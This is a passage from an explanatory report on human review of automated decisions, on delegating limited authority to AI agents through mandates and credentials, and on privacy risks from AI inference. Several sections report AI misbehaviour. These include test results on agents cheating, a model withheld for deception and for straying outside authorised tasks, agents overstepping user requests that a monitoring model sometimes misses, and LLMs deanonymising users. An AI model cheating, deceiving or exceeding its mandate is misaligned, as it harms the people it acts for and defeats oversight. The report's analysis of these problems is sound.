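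Even weak review can be valuable when a system repeats an error, provided that a reviewer who finds the error can stop the system. If an officer has an independent 10% chance of recognising the flaw in each case, she has a 96% chance of spotting it at least once in 30 cases. Stopping the system then prevents hundreds of further losses. But the chances may not be independent, because an officer who does not understand the flaw may miss it in all 30 cases. For such flaws, a bank would do better to have specialists examine some cases soon after each update than to send every case to the same officer.

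### Are some decisions owed to people?

Some objections to automated decisions would remain even if the system never made a mistake. A pupil facing expulsion may want someone to listen to her, understand why she acted as she did and take responsibility for the decision. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that people who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgement. A human judge could one day be a defendant under the same law, but software could not, however accurate it was.

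Human judgement also wrongs people. In a 2007 study of US asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Applicants assigned to the first judge got a human decision, but it is hard to see how such a disparity showed them respect. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that an algorithm for New York bail decisions could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. This was a simulation based on past cases, but if it is even roughly right, reserving bail decisions for judges keeps some people in jail unnecessarily.

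Aziz Huq, a legal scholar, concluded in 2020 that a general right to a human decision was hard to justify, and suggested a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. His proposal suits bail decisions better than asylum claims or school expulsions. Courts can later see whether a released defendant returned for trial, so a developer can measure how well a system predicts it. There is no comparable record of which refused asylum seekers were in danger. Whether a pupil deserves another chance is a value judgment rather than a prediction, so the system has no error rate to compare with the headteacher's.

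The case for requiring a human to decide is strongest when the decision condemns someone's conduct, or when the decision-maker may need to set a rule aside out of mercy. It is much weaker for questions with checkable answers, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a limit. Someone who disputes such an answer mainly needs a quick way to get the facts corrected. For decisions between these cases, an organisation could let people choose whether a human or an AI system decides, but they can choose sensibly only if they know how often each makes mistakes.

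A claim to human judgement also requires more than the review test does. An officer who approves an expulsion in one minute has not listened to anybody, even if her approvals reduce the expected loss. If an institution believes it owes people human judgement, it has to pay for the time that judgement takes. It may still use AI to gather evidence, but the person deciding should see the pupil's own account, not just the AI's summary.

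### Utah's acne pilot

An organisation can change its level of human review over time. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

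The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for twelve months, but only for the services in Nolla's approved proposal. It is not a state endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, which gives it a financial reason to keep errors low after physicians stop checking every case.

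Utah had already used this design for another company, Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they are sent to a pharmacy, review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and then review 5–10% each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these renewals as routine work based on guidelines. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The board also complained that the state had not consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*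 (2026).

Doctors have a professional interest in keeping control of prescriptions, but the board raises a real difficulty. A renewal is routine only if nothing important has changed, and someone or something has to establish that. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether Doctronic's system asks patients the right questions, which physicians can test.

The Doctronic pilot provides some evidence from real decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians over the pilot's first five months. The sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the data, though the state has started an independent review. Physicians were still checking every renewal, so the results do not show how patients fare once those checks stop. Agreement may also overstate accuracy if physicians tend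 to follow the system. Nolla's pilot is newer and involves a harder task, since its system must recognise acne before choosing a treatment.

### How much can a sample reveal?

Suppose Nolla's system prescribes the wrong treatment for 2% of patients and a physician checks 30 random prescriptions a week. The chance that none of the 30 contains an error is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The physician would have to check about 149 prescriptions for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

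At 30 cases a week, that takes five weeks. If the system treats 300 patients a week, it will have issued about 30 wrong prescriptions by then. These figures also assume that the physician recognises every error in the sample. If she recognises only half, the chance that she finds no errors in a week rises to about 74%, and she needs about 299 cases for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

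The earlier stages have limits too. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. With no errors in 500 patients, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. This rate may be acceptable when an error would cause mild skin irritation but not when it would cause a dangerous drug interaction, so a schedule that suits acne creams would be too short for many other medicines. Random samples can also miss rare groups. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and a sample of 30 may include no pregnant patients. The physician can check extra cases from this group, but should count them separately from the random sample when estimating the overall error rate.

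The stages are measured in patients, which reflects the system's experience but not its performance. A safer schedule would also require the error rate to be below a set limit before each relaxation, and would return to full review if later samples exceeded that limit. The patient count should restart after a major update, because evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or environment could invalidate its certificate.

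### Models that adjust authority

Researchers have begun to write formal rules for changing a system's authority as evidence accumulates. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method the organisation has already validated. The executed decision is α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation), where α is between 0 and 1. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund in shares, the reference method recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund invests 50% in shares.

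The scheme sets α partly by a measure called Belief-at-Risk, which multiplies uncertainty about current conditions by the possible consequences and increases when the estimates are unstable. A high Belief-at-Risk reduces the AI's weight. The scheme also accounts for future decisions, because today's choice affects how hard it will be to change course later.

In simulated markets, the scheme scored higher than five simpler rules when the AI was unstable, improving or consistently good. When the AI was consistently poor, a rule that quickly reverted to the reference method did slightly better. With an AI that began to fail, the fund gained 5.6% a year under the scheme and lost 2.5% a year when it followed the AI alone. With a very good AI, the scheme's caution reduced annual growth from 8.9% to 6.1%.

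The comparison favours the scheme because the score measures the kind of objective the scheme was designed to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the scheme only tied for first with a simple confidence threshold. The paper tests it by replaying historical market data with stored AI outputs, and the scheme has not controlled live decisions. It also doesn't transfer easily to many of the decisions people worry about most. A fund can invest an amount halfway between two recommendations, but there is no halfway option when a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug or a school decides whether to expel a pupil.

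Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, examines how to use a limited amount of review in a chain of AI systems. Suppose a system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, and the organisation wants 80% of final results to be right. Reviewers must then check about 85% of outputs. Checking every output would raise the figure only to about 84%, so reaching 90% would require a better system, better reviewers or an easier task. This calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, so the real limit is probably lower.

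The same paper describes "masking", in which corrected results hide how often the system is wrong. In its reconstructed example of software development, 62% of outputs were right before a reviewer corrected them and 90% afterwards. A manager who saw only the second figure might remove the reviewer, and the success rate would fall towards 62%. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction. Utah can apply this by judging Nolla's system on the prescriptions it proposed, before physicians changed any.

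Azevedo describes the validation as synthetic. The mathematical model counts outputs only as right or wrong, so it cannot distinguish an unsuitable moisturiser from a dangerous drug, a difference the review test captures through L. But recording results before correction is sensible even without the rest of the theory, and it provides the error rate that the review test needs.

### Oversight before the agent acts

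Reviewing individual cases works poorly for an agent that takes dozens of small actions an hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal looks wrong. Approving each message would catch little and take up the time the agent was supposed to save.

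Their alternative is "anticipatory" oversight, in which the principal sets the conditions before the agent starts. She writes a "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the values it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions for returning a matter to her. The group leader might tell the agent to schedule meetings, never to forward unpublished manuscripts, to give students' requests extra weight, and to ask her before refusing the same student twice.

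She then inspects the pattern of actions and revises the agenda. She may discover values she had never thought to write down; for example, she may realize after a week of refusals how much she cares about supervision. She still reviews individual actions, but mainly those that meet the conditions she set in advance. The agenda also depends on technical controls that make the agent follow it.

Baum and colleagues argue that the principal must answer for harm within her role even if her agenda was reasonable and she was not at fault. Answering here means explaining and justifying, which need not involve blame. A student who lost her supervision could demand an explanation from the group leader, who could not simply refer the student to the agent. This would partly meet the demand for human judgement, although the explanation comes after the decision.

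They acknowledge that an agenda and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", producing documents that satisfy an auditor but change nothing. The method also takes a lot of the principal's attention, and a busy principal may leave out of the agenda what she takes for granted. Their analysis of responsibility covers one person supervising agents, so it does not yet fit a bank where several departments share control.

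The account is philosophical, and nobody has tested whether people who write such agendas prevent more harm than people who approve individual actions. A trial could give two groups the same agent and amount of time, then compare the harmful patterns each group missed. Baum and colleagues maintain their standard despite the lack of evidence. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent that cannot reliably follow an agenda or whose actions its principal cannot inspect.

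## How is authority given to an agent, limited and withdrawn?

A principal can give an agent careful instructions, but the people the agent deals with cannot see them. A lender that receives an application from a borrower's agent needs to know whether the borrower authorized the agent and what the agent may agree to. There must also be a way to stop an agent that exceeds its authority. People faced the same problems long before computers when they sent brokers or employees to deal for them, and the law of agency grew out of the resulting disputes.

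### Authority in agency law

Suppose the borrower hires a human mortgage broker and tells him to arrange a new loan at no more than 4.6%. He has actual authority to do that and to take the ordinary steps the job requires, such as asking for a settlement figure. If he signs for 4.9%, he exceeds that authority, but under the doctrine of apparent authority his signature still binds her if her own words or conduct led the lender reasonably to believe that he could agree to that rate. His own assurance that he could is not enough, and a lender that knew about the 4.6% limit could not claim that she had misled it.

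She can also accept the loan afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If she knows the material facts and agrees to the 4.9%, the law generally treats the broker as having had authority from the start. She has to take the whole deal, so she cannot keep the money and refuse the rate. A borrower who finds out what happened and carries on with the new loan may have ratified it by her conduct alone.

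The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in this legal sense. A program cannot consent to act for someone, owe them loyalty or pay damages. The user can still take on obligations through it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms.

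Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs swapped ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether B2C2, the trader that profited, had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority examined what its programmer had known and found no such knowledge. Because those programs followed fixed rules, the programmer's state of mind was a much better guide to their actions than it would be for a language model that chooses a step nobody wrote down.

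If courts treat an agent's message as the borrower's own, a limit she gave the agent but did not disclose to the lender may not protect her against the lender. Courts have not settled how far apparent authority applies to AI agents, but it is safer for her to show the lender the limit before it relies on the agent, as with the broker.

### Where the analogy helps and fails

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and economic theory to identify problems that AI agents share with human agents. An agent often knows more than its principal about the options it rejected. It needs some discretion, because nobody can write an instruction for every situation. It may also serve someone else's interests, as could happen when a borrower's bank configures the agent that chooses her loan.

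Kolt finds that the usual ways to control a human agent, such as paying by results, monitoring the work and suing over a betrayal, are less helpful with AI agents. An AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose, may act too fast for anyone to monitor, and may have reasons that are impossible to interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for what they do. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that organisations can trust employees with broad permissions partly because employees don't always act on them, a restraint that organisations cannot assume software will show. For example, a payments clerk who is able and formally allowed to send £50,000 may still query the request because it looks odd.

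Software is easier to control than a person in one respect. A computer can block an agent's request before it has any effect, whereas nothing physically prevents a broker from signing at 4.9%, and the borrower can only seek a remedy afterwards.

### From a password to a limited credential

The crudest way to delegate is to give the agent a password. It can then do everything the borrower can do, the bank cannot tell the two apart, and she can stop the agent only by changing the password. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose a better method based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another and give an app limited access to it. For the borrower, it would work roughly like this:

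1. **Identify the principal.** She logs in, and an identity service issues a digitally signed token that confirms who she is.
2. **Identify the agent.** Another token identifies the software and the company that operates it.
3. **Issue a limited credential.** A delegation token links her to the agent, lists what it may do and sets an expiry date. The signature reveals any later change to the contents.
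4. **Check each action.** When the agent makes a request, the lender's server, or a gateway in front of it, verifies the credential and compares the request with the limits.
5. **Log the result.** The system records what the agent requested, which limits applied and what happened, including refusals.
6. **Revoke the credential.** She, or someone acting for her, cancels it before it expires, and anyone who checks it afterwards rejects it.

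The fourth step matters most, and ordinary software outside the language model should carry it out. If the borrower tells the model never to pay more than £1,000 in fees, it will usually comply, but a gateway that enforces the limit will reject a payment of £1,001 regardless of the model's output.

South and colleagues also want people to be able to state limits in everyday language, which software would translate into precise permissions. A gateway can check a request against "payslips from the last three months" but not against "nothing too personal". The software may mistranslate a limit, so the borrower should see the precise version before signing it.

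An agent's mandate is the recorded statement of what it may do, for whom, up to what limits and until when. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a firm's audit system will need to record the customer, the agent, the mandate that applied, the data the agent used, the instructions or reasoning it followed, what it did, the result, and whether anyone challenged it. The reasoning is the least reliable of these records, since models often leave out what influenced them. The mandate and the action matter more in a dispute because anyone can compare them.

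### Stopping an agent that has already started

Revocation has to reach whoever is about to rely on the credential. If the borrower presses "stop" in her app, a lender that does not check for cancellations will keep accepting the agent's requests. A live check before every action prevents this, but no transaction can then go through while the checking service is down. Many systems use short-lived credentials instead. If the agent must renew its credential every 15 minutes and acts every ten seconds, it could take about 90 more steps after she revokes the credential.

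Agency law has a similar gap. If a borrower dismisses her broker, a lender that has dealt with him and has not heard of the dismissal may still be able to hold her to terms he agrees to afterwards. A broker's authority generally ends when the client dies, but an AI agent will keep applying for loans on the client's behalf until its credential expires or someone cancels it.

An approval can also go out of date before the action is carried out. Shajari separates the most authority a principal is willing to give, the "ceiling", from the authority that current evidence justifies. In one of his examples, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 of its authority and waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42 without anyone editing the policy or changing the agent. A worker program that checked only for approval would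 submit the order. Under Shajari's scheme, the last checkpoint before the market compares version numbers and rejects the order, which then needs new authorisation.

The borrower's mandate could become outdated in the same way. If she accepts a job in another town while her application is pending, she may no longer have a reason to switch, although the credential remains valid. Making the mandate conditional on her expecting to keep the house for three years would help only if somebody told the system about the job. Shajari tested his scheme only in trading, using scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, so it is still only a promising design.

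### When an agent passes work to another agent

A human agent generally needs the principal's consent before delegating a task that involves trust or discretion. Software agents, however, routinely delegate work to other agents. The borrower's agent might use one agent to collect documents, another to compare loans and a third to fill in forms, and these agents may come from different companies.

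*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. An agent should hand over a task only if someone can verify the result, and should break the task into smaller pieces until that is possible. It should also pass on no more authority than the task requires. The paper suggests using credentials that a holder can narrow but not widen. For example, if the borrower's agent may read her payslips and send them to three lenders, it can give the document collector permission only to read two payslips for an hour. If the collector delegates to another agent, it cannot give that agent any broader permission.

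Narrowing each credential does not limit the total spent across all of them. Suppose the borrower allows £1,000 in fees and her agent gives three helpers a limit of £1,000 each. Every helper's limit is within the original one, but together they can spend £3,000. The gateway therefore needs a single running total for all the credentials that descend from her mandate. Cancelling her credential should also cancel them, or a helper may carry on after the agent that engaged it has stopped.

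Accountability also weakens along the chain, because the borrower will probably never know which companies the helpers came from. Under the DeepMind proposal, each agent vouches for the work of the agent it hired and passes signed evidence back up the chain. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not test whether this would work between competing companies. A signed report could also be false, since the signature only proves who made it.

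*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) takes a cautious approach to such chains. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what it can do, whether anyone can undo its actions and how many other agents it controls. A single 3, such as for the power to complete transactions, puts the agent in the highest risk tier even if the other eleven scores are low. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. A bank using this method would therefore have to govern the whole refinancing system as high-risk, even though the document collector may only read files. That seems right, since an error in reading a payslip can end up in a loan application.

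### A mandate for the refinancing

The borrower still owes £200,000 at 5.5%, and leaving the loan would cost her £4,000. Suppose she has 20 years left to pay. Her mandate might look like this:

| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| Principal | The borrower, whose identity her bank has verified |
| Agent | One named service, running a stated model version |
| Purpose | To pay less for her mortgage |
| Permitted lenders | Her present bank, Lender A and Lender B |
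| Loan | Up to £200,000, at a rate fixed for three years |
| Maximum rate | 4.6% |
| Maximum cost | £4,000 to leave the old loan and £1,000 in fees for the new one |
| Data it may disclose | Name, address, mortgage balance and three months' payslips, to permitted lenders only |
| Credit applications | One full application |
| Helpers | Document collection only, with no power to disclose or pay |
| Approval needed | Before it accepts an offer or repays the old loan |
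| Expiry | After 30 days, on completion, or when she revokes it |

Lender A offers 4.4% with fees of £900. The gateway lets the agent apply and send the payslips because the lender, rate, fees and data are within the limits. Over three years, she would save about £6,600 in interest and pay £4,900 in costs, a net saving of about £1,700.

Lender B offers 4.2% with fees of £1,500. The gateway blocks this application because the fees are £500 over the limit, although the loan would leave her £2,300 ahead, £600 more than Lender A's. A fixed limit sometimes blocks a good deal like this one. The agent should be able to show her the offer and ask for a new mandate, but it should not be able to raise the limit itself on the grounds that she would surely agree.

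Suppose the agent applies for Lender A's loan over 35 years. The application would stay within every limit in the mandate, because the rate, fees and amount are all acceptable and the mandate does not mention the length of the loan. But it would defeat the mandate's purpose. Although her monthly payment would fall from about £1,376 to £934, she would pay about £192,000 in interest instead of £130,000 if each rate lasted for the whole term.

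The gateway cannot detect this mistake, because "to pay less for her mortgage" is not a condition it can test. Mills uses the term "goal data" for information about what the consumer wants, and warns that without it an agent will "pursue the wrong objective competently". A maximum term of 20 years would solve the problem in this example. But the next borrower may have forgotten something else, such as the right to make overpayments, and someone who refinances twice in her life will not discover the gaps by experience. Firms that sell such agents should therefore supply standard mandates and improve them as complaints come in.

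### What regulators have proposed

A mandate is useful only if lenders can read it, and the UK has no common format for mandates. Mills found that the UK neither defines agent identity nor keeps a register of agent operators. An agent that applies for a loan has no verified identity, so the lender cannot tell it from an impostor. Payment companies and suppliers of corporate software are developing their own incompatible identity schemes, and the rules for withdrawing authority differ between platforms.

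Existing consent rules don't fit agents well. Under open banking, which lets customers share account data with other firms, a person clicks "approve" and the permission has a set scope and duration. This depends on the person being present to approve, but an agent may act weeks later and deal with several firms. Mills therefore wants consumers to be able to give limited, revocable consent that a firm can verify in real time without asking them to log in again at each step. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden, quoted by Pinsent Masons, also named secure consent "especially for multiple transactions" among the biggest issues.

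Mills recommended that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for agents, including verifiable mandates that cover scope, limits and revocation. Of four possible routes, he preferred to develop the standards through open finance, which would extend data sharing from bank accounts to savings, insurance, investments and lending. Industry would write them with the regulator's input. The drawback is that agents may spread before the standards exist. He expected that, without clear rules on liability, cautious firms would ignore a customer's advance permission and demand their own confirmation at every step, leaving the agent little to do.

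The FCA has accepted at least part of this. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported on 19 October that the FCA plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) the same day, giving examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its work with firms testing AI. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), this guidance concentrates on governance and accountability, operational resilience, and duties to consumers, especially vulnerable ones. It helps firms apply existing rules and adds no AI-specific ones. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reported at the end of November that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits.

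Firms have to prepare for customers' agents before any common standard exists. Albu reports that the FCA expects them to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents it has, what it may do, and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs. A lender could reasonably refuse for now, but if most lenders did, borrowers would probably go back to sharing their passwords.

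Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to restrict each agent's tools and data before launch, give agents identities that trace back to a responsible person or department, and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, which would stop a junior employee from using an agent to open restricted files.

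In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with technical standards. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity protocols, including OAuth, to agents. The centre asked industry how to identify agents, limit their access, trace their actions to a person and keep tamper-resistant logs. NIST also began a wider initiative on agent standards that month. The proposed project concentrates on agents inside an organisation, where one employer can issue all the credentials. The borrower's case is harder because her agent's provider, her bank and the new lender may be three separate organisations that have never agreed on whose credentials to trust.

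### Do agents stay within their limits?

Most UK financial firms have so far given agents little authority. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) describes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as starting payments or executing trades. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, only about half reported continuous monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Many firms could therefore have written limits on their agents but no regular way to check whether the agents stay within them.

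Results from controlled tests vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The tracker cannot predict how often a mortgage agent would break a fee limit, because it measures cheating on tasks rather than exceeding a mandate, and because scenarios designed to reveal misconduct will produce more of it than routine work does. It is still useful for comparing models. The rates for two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, so knowing the supplier is little help in predicting how an agent will behave, and a mandate should specify the model version. Even an agent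 with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

A newer model can also be worse at keeping to its instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal linked the decision to more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

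The episode shows that testing before release can stop an unsuitable model, but this depended on OpenAI setting the standard, running the tests and accepting the delay. A bank whose agent switches automatically to each new model relies on its supplier to do all three every time. It would be safer to suspend the agent's authority to make payments until the new version passes the bank's own tests, and to keep the gateway's limits however good the results. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes similar guardrails in the FCA's work on AI and cyber resilience, including limits on permissions and human approval for higher-risk actions.

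### How often do people refuse permission?

The best published figures on approval prompts come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask before it edits a file or runs a command. In a March 2026 article on a new permission mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Like the recruitment officer's 99% agreement rate, this figure does not prove carelessness unless we know how many of the approved requests were harmful.

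People also stop wanting to see approval prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for programmers, who know what the agent should be doing and can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but a borrower has neither advantage.

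One way to reduce permission requests is to limit in advance what an agent can access. Within those limits it can act without asking, because it can do less damage. In 2025 Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

Another response is to have a second model judge each action. The permission mode that Anthropic described in March does this, blocking actions that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Such a check is probably better than none, and perhaps better than a tired person approving requests. It is much weaker than a gateway that rejects every payment above £1,000, so it suits limits that nobody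 can express as a number.

Under the refinancing mandate, the agent needs the borrower's approval only before it accepts an offer or repays the old loan. These steps deserve her full attention, and the information she sees matters as much as her approval. The agent may describe the 35-year loan simply as a saving of £442 a month, so the lender should send its own figures directly to her, including the length of the loan and the total interest. Her approval should cover that exact offer and lapse if the agent or the lender later changes any term.

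## What happens to sensitive information when a system can reason over it?

The borrower's mandate lets her agent send three months' payslips only to the permitted lenders. A gateway can enforce that limit on files, but controlling a message to Lender A that mentions the nursery deposit in her bank transactions is much harder, because the agent has just written that text and no rule about files covers it.

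Organisations have mostly protected information by deciding who may open each record. That worked fairly well with human readers, who open few records, forget most of what they read and usually know what not to repeat. An agent can read everything its account can open, draw conclusions from records nobody has compared, and put those conclusions into an email, a form or a log. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that call outside tools, therefore treats permission to read information separately from permission to pass it on.

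### Access inherited from an account

An AI assistant at work usually acts through an existing account. If it uses an employee's account, it can open whatever she can. It may have wider access through a service account, which belongs to a program, because administrators often grant enough access for every task the program might perform. According to Digital Watch, the DRCF is concerned that agents with such "non-human identities" may escape the session-based oversight that applies when a person logs in.

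Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is designed to access emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Suppose someone at a bank saved a salary spreadsheet six years ago in a folder open to all staff. The permission was wrong from the start, but hardly anyone would have found the file. An employee who asks the assistant what branch managers earn may now get the answer in seconds.

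Companies label sensitive material to keep it away from the assistant, but the labels work only if the software enforces them. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) describes how Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even though data loss prevention rules were in force. Microsoft blamed a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Those folders hold a user's own messages, so most people probably saw nothing they could not have opened themselves. But a summary may lose the original's label, and an employee can paste it into a message to anyone.

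### Harmless records, sensitive conclusions

Some sensitive facts appear in no single record. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who posts a conference acceptance email with the name hidden. Another post mentions food near the campus, the platform displays the researcher's city, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors. No single item identifies the researcher as the poster, but a system that compares them can. This is called the mosaic effect. Starting with a few personal details, the paper's test system used public sources to build profiles that were more than 90% accurate, within ten minutes and for less than $3.

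Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify the people behind anonymous profiles. They took the profiles of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and had the agent search the web for each person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%) and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who do. The researchers point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues. The agent is cheaper, and many people's privacy has depended in practice on such searches being too expensive.

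Governments faced this problem long before AI. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in the US in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. For example, fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and port bookings might together show when a ship will sail. This "classification by compilation" depends on an official noticing the compilation. An AI agent summarising next month's logistics could produce such a compilation in seconds, on a network that is not approved for classified information.

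The idea is also easy to abuse, since officials can describe almost any record as a piece of a larger picture. David Pozen, a legal scholar, criticised US agencies in 2005 for withholding information on such speculative grounds. A bank that applied the same reasoning without limits would have to restrict access to every transaction record it holds. It would do better to restrict particular conclusions, such as whether a customer is ill, whichever records they come from.

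### Traits nobody disclosed

A system can also use hints to infer a trait that isn't recorded anywhere. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, location, income, education, occupation, relationship status and place of birth. One user had complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly inferred that the user was from Melbourne, where drivers make this turn. The best result was about 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Tools that strip personal details from text did not prevent many of the inferences, because the models could still use dialect and context.

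The researchers had labelled the profiles by hand, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers more than the truth. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) instead used labels that Reddit users had given themselves. From 93,591 comments by 208 people, a model that simply read each user's comments got age and sex right about 92% of the time. The paper's own method was right about 85% of the time, but it also identified the posts behind each conclusion, typically around 3% of a person's history. Those posts alone gave the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. Someone who wants to hide a trait may therefore need to edit only a few posts, if they can find out which ones. On invented profiles covering all eight attributes, the methods scored between 87% and 89%. All of these tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

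Neither study shows that a bank could infer 85% of its customers' secrets, since random guessing would get sex right about half the time, and a pregnancy or an illness may leave few traces. Wrong inferences also do harm. If the refinancing adviser wrongly concludes from pharmacy payments that the borrower is pregnant, it may change its forecast of how long she will stay in her house, and she won't know what to correct.

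European law gives extra protection to "special category" data, including health, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership. In a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection can extend to a partner's name, because the name may indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. An ordinary record can therefore become sensitive because of what a reader can infer from it.

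### What may the agent tell a lender?

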